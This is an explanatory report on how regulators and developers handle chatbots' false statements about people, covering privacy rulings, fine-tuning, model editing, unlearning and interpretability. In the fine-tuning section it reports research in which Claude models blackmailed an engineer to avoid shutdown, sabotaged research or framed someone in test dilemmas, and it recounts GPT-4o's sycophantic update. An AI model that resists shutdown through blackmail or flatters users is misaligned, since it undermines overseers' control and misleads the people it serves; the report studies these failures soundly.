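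Canadian federal law requires personal data to be accurate enough for its purpose. A summary that helps a landlord choose between tenants, for example, needs to be much more reliable than a wedding speech. Users therefore needed to know roughly how often ChatGPT was wrong about people, but OpenAI had never measured this for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In OpenAI's own tests on subjects such as history and science, GPT-4 was right 70 to 80 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower on average. When regulators asked for figures on personal information, OpenAI cited an outside study with a 3 percent error rate. That study tested how well models summarised a document they had been given, which is much easier than recalling facts about a stranger.

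The regulators also criticised OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT in this state. One of its cofounders had told the media that factual accuracy was the company's biggest concern before the launch, and that it went ahead because the model seemed somewhat more factual and safer than others already available. This shows that OpenAI foresaw errors of this kind, which matters for blame as well as for privacy law.

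OpenAI has since started using a tool that masks private individuals' names and contact details before training. When someone asks for a correction, OpenAI can prompt the model to search the web before it answers questions about that person. For public figures, it can now block a single false detail and leave the rest, which it had told Schrems it couldn't do. It has also begun to publish tests of how accurate its models are about people. On one test that asks for biographies, GPT-5-Thinking had an error rate of 3.7 percent without web search and 1.0 percent with it.

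The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that these changes gave people an adequate way to correct false outputs. It called the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI had broken the law but its new measures and promises were enough if it kept to them. Quebec's regulator reached the same conclusion about individual rights, but not about consent or how long OpenAI keeps data. The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI had trained its models on scraped data without the consent their laws require. They also found that it could not obtain that consent, so better handling of corrections would not solve the problem.

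The federal regulator relied heavily on what OpenAI told it. Its own laboratory tests covered only the two older models, and OpenAI itself made the claim that web search dealt with the risk of false outputs. Elsewhere in the findings, the regulators note that search is not always active and so doesn't fully resolve their concerns about accuracy. A better test would be to ask ChatGPT about a few hundred people who had requested corrections, using many different wordings, and count how often the falsehoods came back.

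### The Italian fine

Italy's regulator acted much earlier than Canada's. It temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and one condition for lifting the block was that OpenAI give people a way to have their data corrected or erased. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. The introduction to Chiara's (2025) *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* lists accuracy among the violations, but his detailed account shows the regulator never ruled on it. The fine was for other failures, including an unreported data breach, missing age checks and no clearly identified legal basis for training.

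The Italian regulator left accuracy out because of the GDPR's *one-stop-shop* rule, under which a company based in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for its activities across the EU. OpenAI gained a recognised base in Ireland on 15 February 2024. The Italian regulator considered the inaccuracy violation still ongoing at that date, so it sent the matter to the Irish regulator. It kept the violations it considered complete.

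On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the entire decision. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction, not on whether OpenAI had broken the law. The court thought the whole case should have moved to Ireland once OpenAI had a base there, whether or not the violations were continuing.

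The fine had been the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Regulators did get some changes from OpenAI, which within weeks of the 2023 block had published a privacy notice, introduced age checks and given people a way to opt out of training. But none of this settled the question in the noyb complaints of whether a company that can only block a false statement has complied with the duty to correct it. The Irish regulator now has both complaints and the Italian file on accuracy.

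### Whether the model contains the false statement

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, published by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information in July 2024, argues that language models store no personal data, so merely keeping one does not count as processing personal data under the GDPR. People could still ask the provider or operator to correct or delete the inputs and outputs of a system built on the model, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*. On this view, OpenAI would have to ensure that ChatGPT's answers about Holmen were accurate but would not have to remove anything from the model.

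Others disagree. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), points out that models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this kind of memorisation can make models themselves personal data. European regulators had mixed reactions to the Hamburg view. Their joint task force on ChatGPT had already concluded that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", as Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* reports.

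Whether a model stores a statement about a person probably depends on the statement. If a model can recite someone's address from a web page, it makes little practical difference that the address is spread across weights instead of saved in a file. But the false story about Holmen probably never appeared in any training document, so there may be no false record to delete, only weights that made such a story likely. Schrems's birthday could be either kind of case. If ChatGPT gives the same wrong date however people ask, that is hard to distinguish from a stored error, but if the date keeps changing, ChatGPT is guessing.

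The Hamburg view is also less lenient toward companies than it may seem. If people have a right to correct outputs about them, blocking their names doesn't obviously satisfy that right, because the system still doesn't give an accurate answer.

### Whether a filter is enough

noyb's position that nobody may use such a system to generate data about individuals would not ban chatbots. OpenAI could comply by having ChatGPT refuse to discuss people. But a chatbot that couldn't discuss any politician or historian who is still alive would be much less useful, and the Canadian regulators considered freedom of expression as well as privacy for this reason.

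The argument for accepting filters is that they prevent most of the harm, because a false accusation does its damage mainly when other people read it. Even noyb accepts that the damage may be more limited if the company doesn't share the false data. The Canadian regulators thought that guaranteeing a correction might be "almost impossible", in which case blocking might be the only workable alternative. A company that had to withdraw its model until it could guarantee a correction might never be able to offer it again.

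However, a filter may not be what the person asked for. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, complained to Poland's regulator after ChatGPT gave false biographical information about him. He wanted to know what data OpenAI held about him and how the company had obtained it. He writes that OpenAI at one point tried to comply by blocking the generation of data about him, which he calls "an obvious misunderstanding".

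Magnussen and Böhme give several reasons why filters fall short. Someone has to notice and report a false statement before a filter can block it, and the person it harms may never see it. Filters also block true information and put nothing accurate in place of what they remove. This takes away people's control over how others see them, which Magnussen and Böhme regard as part of privacy.

They don't think unlearning solves the problem either. Most unlearning research tries to remove or hide information, whereas a correction also has to supply the right information. Removal can work fairly well if the error is an old address or a wrong fact from the training data. It works much less well when the model confuses two people with the same name or mixes up who did what. Martin Bernklau's articles about other people's crimes were accurate, so making a model forget them would remove evidence that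 he was the reporter.

Web search comes closer to rectification because it can replace a false answer with a true one and cite the source. It seems to have worked for Holmen. But it depends on accurate pages about the right person, and a search for someone with little online presence may find none, or only pages about a namesake. Accurate pages may not be enough either, since Copilot could search the web when it called Bernklau a criminal.

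A filter is therefore a better remedy for some people than for others. Holmen, who has no public role, might be happy if ChatGPT never mentioned him again, but a journalist whose name is blocked could lose readers and work. It would make sense to let the person choose between a block and an attempt at correction, but under the procedure OpenAI described in Canada, the company decides. OpenAI also described its more precise blocking only for public figures, so a private person may still have to accept a block on their whole name.

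Letting people choose would not help anyone who can't pass the identity check. For them, noyb's stricter approach makes more sense, at least for the most damaging statements. A chatbot could refuse by default to say whether a private individual has committed a crime, and nobody would have to prove their identity to benefit. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to withhold private or sensitive information, and told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that this worked 98 and 100 percent of the time in its own tests. OpenAI provided nothing to corroborate those figures, and it had no measure of how often the models repeated rumours about people.

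## Ways to change a trained model and how well they hold

When someone reports that a model has made a false statement about them, OpenAI may try to fine-tune the model and uses a blocklist if that fails. Developers have several other options, from adding a note to the model's input to training a new model from scratch. These repairs differ in how soon they take effect, how much else they change and how likely the error is to return.

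### Instructions and retrieved documents

The quickest repair is to change what the model reads. Most chatbots have a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the software places before the user's message. Microsoft could have added a sentence saying that Martin Bernklau is a journalist who reported on trials and was never a defendant in them. That sentence would influence every token the model wrote about him without changing the weights. An operator can make or withdraw such a change for all users within hours.

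A single system prompt can't hold a correction for everyone who needs one, so the software can keep the corrections in a database, look up any name the user mentions and add the matching note to the conversation. This is a form of *retrieval*, as is web search. Someone can read, check and change one person's note without touching anyone else's, much as a clerk corrects a record.

However, the model still writes the answer, and Magnussen and Böhme point out that a model can introduce an error while processing correct data about a person. A note in the input therefore makes the right answer more likely but not certain. The note also applies only in that product, so a chatbot that another company builds on the same model may still repeat the old error.

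### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages. The company first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or by other models. It then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model answers many prompts, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a correction that waited for the next update could take a couple of months to reach users.

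It is hard to predict how far a correction made this way will spread. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, Claude's developer, in *Teaching Claude Why*. Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different materials, then measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

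The obvious approach, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI system resisting a similar temptation, reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI system in the examples also reasoned about its ethical obligations, the rate fell to about 3 percent, although the AI had behaved equally well in both sets of examples.

In the most efficient training examples, which looked quite different from the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI system gives careful advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test, and the advice carried over better to new situations. Training on examples like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky, because the developer loses a warning sign while most of the problem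 remains. The model trained on advice did best in an older version of those audits.

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on examples similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in unfamiliar situations. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AI systems behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

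Anthropic's researchers designed both the training and the tests, worked mostly with small and mid-sized models, and say they don't fully understand why some materials work better than others. They studied conduct, so the results may not apply to factual errors. If they do apply, a developer who wants a model to stop confusing court reporters with defendants should include training examples that explain how to tell the two apart, because a list of corrected answers may do little for people who aren't on it.

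The effect of a correction also depends on what the model learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can adopt different values after identical fine-tuning if they previously learned from different documents about how they should behave. A developer therefore can't predict what a correction will do from its examples alone.

### Editing one fact

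Fine-tuning is poorly suited to correcting a single fact, such as a wrong birthday. *Model editing* alters one fact by directly changing chosen weights, usually in seconds or minutes. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They meant it as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and did not recommend it for large-scale use.

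ROME treats part of the model as a lookup table. Each layer of a language model contains a block of weights called a feed-forward network. According to ROME's designers, the first half of this block turns a subject such as "Eiffel Tower" into a list of numbers, the *key*. The second half multiplies the key by a grid of weights, *W*, to get another list, the *value*, which carries facts about the subject to later layers. To change a fact, ROME works as follows:

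1. It picks a layer that strongly affects the answer.
2. It records the key *k* for the subject.
3. It searches for a value *v* that would make the model give the new answer.
4. It changes *W* so that *k* produces *v*.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give a simplified formula for the last step:

new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

The term *v* − *Wk* is the gap between the value the developer wants and the one the model produces now. Multiplying it by *k*ᵀ, the key written as a row, gives a grid of the same shape as *W*. Dividing by *k*ᵀ*k*, the squared length of the key, makes the change just large enough to close the gap. This is a *rank-one* update because every row of the added grid is a multiple of *k*ᵀ.

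An example with two weights shows how such an edit can go wrong. Let the weights be *w* = (1, −0.75). To get an answer, multiply each weight by the matching number in the key and add the results:

- key A, (1, 0), gives 1 − 0 = 1
- key B, (0.6, 0.8), gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

Suppose the answer for A should be 0 and the answer for B is already right. The gap for A is 0 − 1 = −1 and the squared length of its key is 1, so the formula gives an update of (−1, 0), which makes the new weights (0, −0.75). Key A now gives 0, but key B gives −0.75 × 0.8 = −0.6. The edit made B's answer wrong because the two keys overlap.

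To keep B's answer unchanged, the update has to be *orthogonal* to B's key, meaning that multiplying the two together in the same way gives zero. The update (−1, 0.75) is orthogonal, since −0.6 + 0.6 = 0. It changes the weights to (0, 0), so A gives 0 and B still gives 0. But its length is 1.25 instead of 1, and this larger change can damage other answers. A third key C, (0, 1), originally gave −0.75. The smaller update would have left that answer alone, while the larger one changes it to 0. If the developer protects C as well, no edit is possible, because in two dimensions only an update of (0, 0) is orthogonal to both keys.

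The full version of ROME partly allows for this by computing the update that disturbs existing facts least while still making the new one exact (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*). *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) goes further and removes from each edit any part that would affect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, so in theory the model's answers about those facts can't change.

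A key contains far fewer than 100,000 numbers, so 100,000 facts leave hardly any direction completely free. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if the protected keys barely use it. This makes the protection approximate, and it covers only facts that resemble the sample.

### Thousands of edits

Suresh and Hariharan repeated AlphaEdit's experiments and then continued well past the original 3,000 edits. One of their tests replaces true facts with false ones, so that researchers can tell whether an answer comes from the edit. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights:

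| Edits made | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when the question is reworded | Still right about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 60.8% | 52.9% |

After 2,000 edits, the model had nearly all the new facts but scored about 20 percentage points lower on questions about similar subjects. After 5,000, its preference between the old and new answers was no better than chance. The partial recovery at 10,000 is puzzling. Another model, GPT-J, recovered almost completely, and Suresh and Hariharan can't say whether this was real or came from how they measured it.

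The edits also damaged general abilities. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by the 10,000th edit, and the model became worse at telling which requests to refuse. On two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, most edits failed from the start, possibly because those models combine or rescale their weights in ways AlphaEdit's mathematics does not account for.

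Newer methods hold up better. Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to growth in the weights. If a method ignores earlier edits, the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits. If it takes earlier edits into account, as AlphaEdit does, they grow at most with the logarithm of that number. Their own method keeps growth below a fixed limit. After each edit, it adjusts the weights to match those it would have produced by making all the edits at once. The match is exact only under certain conditions, such as editing a single layer.

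When Liu and colleagues made edits one at a time, AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000. Suresh and Hariharan made theirs in batches of 100, which may be why AlphaEdit lasted longer in their tests. After 10,000 edits with the new method, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer 91.3 percent of the time, and its MMLU score was only two points lower than after the first 1,000. But it gave the new answer to reworded questions only 49 percent of the time, and it scored 8.8 percent on keeping unrelated answers unchanged. That score may be low partly because of the test, since even unedited models do badly on some tests of this kind.

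Two other results from 2026 are also encouraging. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes a normalisation step that lets early edits stabilise later ones, in experiments with up to 20,000 edits. *ALOE* (2026) reports a method that made at least 95.5 percent of its edits successfully and left at least 98.1 percent of unrelated answers unchanged, though it had a drawback elsewhere and was tested on no more than 1,301 edits. However, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) concludes that existing methods either achieve only simple memorisation or fail to stop the model from degrading.

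### Editing under realistic use

Many of the high success rates come from generous tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and used six methods to edit in the right answers, starting from the original model each time. By the usual measure, about 96 percent of such edits succeed. But when the edited Llama 2 model had to answer the questions as it would for a user, it was right only 38.5 percent of the time on average.

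The usual measure uses *teacher forcing*, in which the software feeds the model the correct tokens as it goes along, so an early mistake can't spoil the rest of the answer. The measure also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one. This hides a lot of errors. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating his name.

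Single edits had minor effects on unrelated answers, but results were much worse after 1,000 successive edits. Most methods then got an average of 9.3 percent of the edited questions right, while a simple form of fine-tuning got 40.5 percent. On average, the models preserved 21.3 percent of unrelated answers. GRACE, which stores edits in a separate module, raised that average considerably by preserving every unrelated answer, but it got only about 2 percent of the edited questions right.

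A useful correction should also change the model's answers to questions that depend on the corrected fact. If a developer corrects a model's information about who employs a woman, the model should no longer give the old employer's address when someone asks where she works. Earlier researchers found that edited models rarely applied new facts in this way. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, asked newer models such questions in an ordinary chat. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 after a ROME edit. It usually either used the new fact correctly or ignored it, with 57 percent of answers getting full marks and 24 percent getting none.

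The same experiments showed a side effect that matters for statements about people. After an edit with MEMIT, a successor to ROME, the models rated the new answer as more probable than the right one on 70 to 75 percent of other questions about the same subject. If a developer corrected a man's birthplace to Oslo, for example, the model might rate "Oslo" as a more likely answer than his wife's name when asked whom he married. Ye and colleagues measured this by having the models complete sentences, so it may be less common in a chat. Lowering one setting that many later methods had copied from ROME and MEMIT also reduced the problem, so some of it comes from poor engineering and could be fixed.

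An edit can also fail when a model reasons before answering. *CRANE* (2026) describes text-and-image models whose written reasoning rejects the edited fact because it conflicts with the picture. Teacher forcing misses this failure too, because the model doesn't write out its reasoning.

Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than ten billion weights, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models behind commercial chatbots. Only the companies that own those larger models can edit them.

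### Unlearning

*Unlearning* aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it can't run its training backwards, so a developer has to get a similar result by training the model further. The developer typically supplies examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep. Training then adjusts the weights until the model does badly on the first set and still does well on the second. This takes less computing than training a new model, but Magnussen and Böhme note that it still takes a lot, and that finding all the data the model should forget can be difficult.

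Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) write in *Distance Is Not Enough* that unlearned models often fail to stay unlearned, because brief further training can revive the knowledge they seemed to have lost. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that recent studies consistently find unlearned models leaking the information even without further training. The rate varies with the method and kind of data, but these results suggest that unlearning often hides information without removing it.

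This makes unlearning hard to rely on for a product that keeps changing. A company that fine-tunes its model every few months would have to check after each update that the information was still gone. If it publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, and the company can't check the result.

Resistance to relearning can also be a misleading measure of success, because a model that has become bad at learning in general will be slow to relearn what it forgot. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) found that two models could be similarly resistant even though one was substantially worse at learning new tasks. Chen and colleagues point out that the size of the change to the weights can mislead too, since a large random change can wreck the model. They got more durable results by concentrating the changes on weights that mattered for the unwanted data and sparing those that mattered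 for everything else.

### Going back to an earlier version

A developer that keeps earlier versions of a model can undo a bad change by restoring one of them. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o noticeably *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

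In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it published a longer account describing several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

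OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and internal monitoring had made it clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it promised to:

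- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- let problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality block a release, even when the measurements look good
- give more weight to the judgement of expert testers
- let some users try new versions early and give feedback
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The repair succeeded in that OpenAI removed a harmful change within days. OpenAI also gave the public a much fuller explanation than Microsoft gave Bernklau. But its accounts don't include measurements of how sycophantic the model was before the update or after the rollback, so readers can't use them to check its claim that the restored version was "more balanced". The rollback also removed any improvements in the update.

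Restoring an old version helps only if that version lacked the fault. For a false statement like the one about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, there may be no earlier version that would have described him correctly. The developer could instead retrain from scratch, leaving out the documents that caused the problem. Retraining is the surest way to remove a document's influence, provided no copies remain in the training text, but it can take months and is far too expensive to do for one person. Companies regularly train new models, so they can leave a document out of the next one at little extra cost. Leaving out documents would do little for someone like Bernklau, whose articles were accurate. A new model may also make new mistakes.

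### What the repairs imply for the uncorrectability claim

These results suggest that a developer who can't locate an error inside a model may still be able to correct it. That makes locating errors less important, though the results provide little evidence about whether anyone can do it. Using ROME requires choosing where to edit the model, but most of the other repairs don't. OpenAI removed the sycophancy while its explanation of the cause was still provisional. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude to advise people about their dilemmas, which improved its conduct when it faced dilemmas itself.

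The confinement claim is better supported. It is too strong if it means that any change to the weights will do noticeable damage everywhere, because single edits left most unrelated answers unchanged in the tests by Yang and colleagues. But an edit can affect answers to other questions about the same person, and the damage can build up over thousands of edits. Methods improved quickly in 2026, so it is still unclear how much of this researchers can eliminate. The claim hardly applies to a database of corrections, since adding a note about one person doesn't change the weights or anyone else's notes. For most false statements about individuals, such a database looks like a better repair than editing the model, unless the law requires the company to change the weights as well.

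The evidence is strongest for the confirmation claim. GPT-4o passed OpenAI's tests and was still sycophantic. Edits that scored 96 percent under teacher forcing often failed when the model wrote its own answers, and training Claude on examples like those in a test improved its behavior little outside that test. But other tests, or the public, exposed these failures fairly quickly. Developers can therefore discover that a repair has failed and estimate how often it fails, though they can't show that it will always work. They are more likely to find failures if they use tests that played no part in designing the repair and repeat them whenever the model changes. At the rate OpenAI updated GPT-4o, that would mean rechecking every correction about five times a year.

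## What interpretability can locate, change and confirm

A developer can fine-tune a model or restore an older version without knowing what happens inside it. *Interpretability* research tries to explain a model's outputs by examining the internal computations that produce them. If it succeeded completely, it would refute the uncorrectability claim, because an engineer could find what caused a false answer, change only that, and look again to confirm that the error was gone. Researchers have made the most progress on the first of these steps, finding the cause.

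### Neurons and features

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units called *neurons*. For every token, a neuron combines its inputs into a single number, its *activation*. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the input to later layers. The activation depends on the text, while the model's weights stay the same. To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common.

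For a long time this gave confusing results, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. According to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), the most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so must use each neuron for several. Researchers therefore began to look for *features*, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) defines as patterns of activity across many neurons, each corresponding to one concept a person can understand.

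The standard tool for finding features is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that researchers train on the first one's activations. It takes a list of activations *x* and gives each of its candidate features a strength *f*, which is zero for most of them. It then tries to rebuild *x* by adding up the features' directions *d*, each multiplied by its strength:

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

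Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

(distance between *x* and *x̂*)² + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …).

The first part of the autoencoder's training loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using too many features at once, which makes the autoencoder sparse, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains.

Suppose a model has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The neurons' activations are (3, 4). The autoencoder can rebuild this exactly from 3 of the first feature and 4 of the second, at a penalty of 7λ, or from 5 of the third feature alone, at a penalty of 5λ. It will use the third feature because the penalty is lower. Someone who looked at the neurons separately would see that both are active but might miss that together they represent one concept.

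Researchers still have to label the features by reading the passages that activate them. A feature can help reconstruct activations without affecting the model's output, so researchers also need experiments to check whether it does.

### How Claude came to name the wrong paper

Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, names a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. The guess is reasonable because Karpathy works in that field, but it is less clear why the model guessed instead of answering "I don't know".

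Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated this at Anthropic by means of *attribution graphs*, which map how features influence each other on the way to an answer. They build and test such a graph as follows:

1. They train a replacement for the model's neurons that consists of 30 million features.
2. They run it on one prompt and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
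3. They calculate how much each active feature strengthens or weakens later features and the final answer.
4. They drop the weak connections and group features with related meanings by hand.
5. They strengthen or suppress a group of features in the original model and see whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement, which only approximates the original model.

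They compared several questions about named people:

| Person in the question | "Known name or answer" features | "Can't answer" features | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin, an unknown name | Not active enough to matter | Active | Says it can't tell which sport he plays |
| Michael Jordan | Active | Weak or inactive | Basketball |
| Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher | Inactive | Active | Says it can't name a paper |
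| Andrej Karpathy | Weakly active | Suppressed | Names a paper he did not write |

The "can't answer" features seem to be active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Features for familiar names suppress them, which normally lets the model answer questions it has information about. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress them even though the model could not name one of his papers, and the model then produced a plausible title.

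The experiments mostly supported this. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features strongly enough in the question about Karpathy, the model declined to answer. But these changes had to be much larger than the features' normal activity. Strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features also did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. They concluded they had found only part of the mechanism.

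This is still good evidence against the absolute form of the location claim. The graph shows a failure in whatever normally stops the model from guessing. It doesn't show a place where the model stores the falsehood, and there may be no such place. Locating the failure is more useful for a repair, since correcting Karpathy's list of papers would do nothing for other people whose names are familiar to the model but whose work it can't recall. Something similar may have happened with Martin Bernklau, whose name appeared on many articles, but only someone with access to the model's weights and the search results it received could check.

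It is much less clear how often such a trace will succeed. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. In another example, the model seemed to choose a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a retest of that work, notes that the original researchers found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems. When they inserted a different word's feature in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70 percent of the time. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. A company could not have investigated every complaint this way in 2025, though AI agents can now do some of the work.

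### Tracing an answer to its training text

An engineer can also look for the cause of an error in the training data. The simplest method is to search for text that matches the model's answer. OLMoTrace, a tool from the non-profit laboratory Ai2, does this within seconds for models whose training data Ai2 has published. It would find the web page containing a private telephone number that a model had repeated. It would be less helpful with the story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, which probably never appeared anywhere before ChatGPT wrote it.

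*Influence functions* can connect an answer to documents that don't contain it. They estimate how much more or less likely the answer would have been if the model had trained on a given document slightly more:

influence ≈ *g*(answer)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(document).

Here *g* is the list of small changes to the weights that would make a piece of text more likely, and *H* corrects for the model's predictions being more sensitive to some changes than to others. If we leave out *H*, and a model has two weights with *g*(answer) = (1, 0), then a document with *g* = (2, 1) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, so training on it made the answer more likely. A document with *g* = (−1, 2) scores −1, so training on it made the answer less likely.

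In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that the influence on a typical answer was spread over many training documents, which fits Resnik's view that a false association can come from thousands of accurate texts. The method is an approximation, and the only direct way to check it is to retrain the model without those documents and see what changes.

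Behaviour is easier to trace to training examples in fine-tuning than in pre-training, because fine-tuning uses far fewer examples. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had studied preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers, in Ai2's open models. Goodfire predicted how the training would change the model's behaviour and traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. It then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader improvements. This is close to debugging ordinary software, where finding the cause leads directly to the repair.

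It was possible because Ai2 publishes its data and training methods. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it keeps no record of which documents changed which weights. Influence functions don't require that record, only the model, the training data and a lot of computing, all of which OpenAI had for its own models. Outsiders can't use influence functions on ChatGPT.

### Steering a model and training it differently

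Once researchers know which pattern of activity goes with a behaviour, they can add or remove it while the model runs. This is called *steering*. To make a *steering vector*, they run the model on prompts that produce the behaviour and on similar prompts that don't, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. If the averages are (4, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 1) for ordinary ones, the vector is (3, 0). The software then changes each activation *h* to

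*h* + α × (steering vector),

where α sets the strength. With α = −1, an activation of (3.5, 2) becomes (0.5, 2), and the answer should be less flattering. The weights don't change, so the operator can switch the correction off again.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced *persona vectors*, steering vectors for character traits. They built a program that produces a vector from a written description of a trait, and focused on evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. In two open models with seven and eight billion weights, they used the vectors to detect when a model was drifting towards a trait and to find the training examples likely to cause it. They also tried adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that training would move the weights less in that direction, and removed the vector afterwards. This did less damage to the models' general abilities than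 subtracting the vector once the trait had formed.

Steering can have side effects. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "known answer" features in the question about Michael Jordan, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies even though it could answer. A developer who used those features to stop the false answer about Karpathy would have to check how many good answers were also lost.

Finding where a model processes a fact may not show where to change it. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023 with the method that ROME's designers had used to choose which layer to edit. Its results barely predicted which layer was best for replacing a fact. Information passes through many layers, so an edit in one can override what another contributes. Hase's finding undermined one of the main arguments for model editing, that researchers can find a fact in a model and change it there.

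AxBench, a 2025 comparison of ways to steer two open Gemma models, was a second disappointment. Telling the model what to do in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. They also did worse at detecting concepts in text than simple methods such as taking the difference between averages.

Researchers have since become more selective about these tools. In the interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire staff discuss why sparse autoencoders sometimes detect hallucinations and harmful intent less well than simple classifiers trained directly on activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Other methods have steered models better. In *Returning to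 the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons without extra training and found that these steered open models about as well as trained methods.

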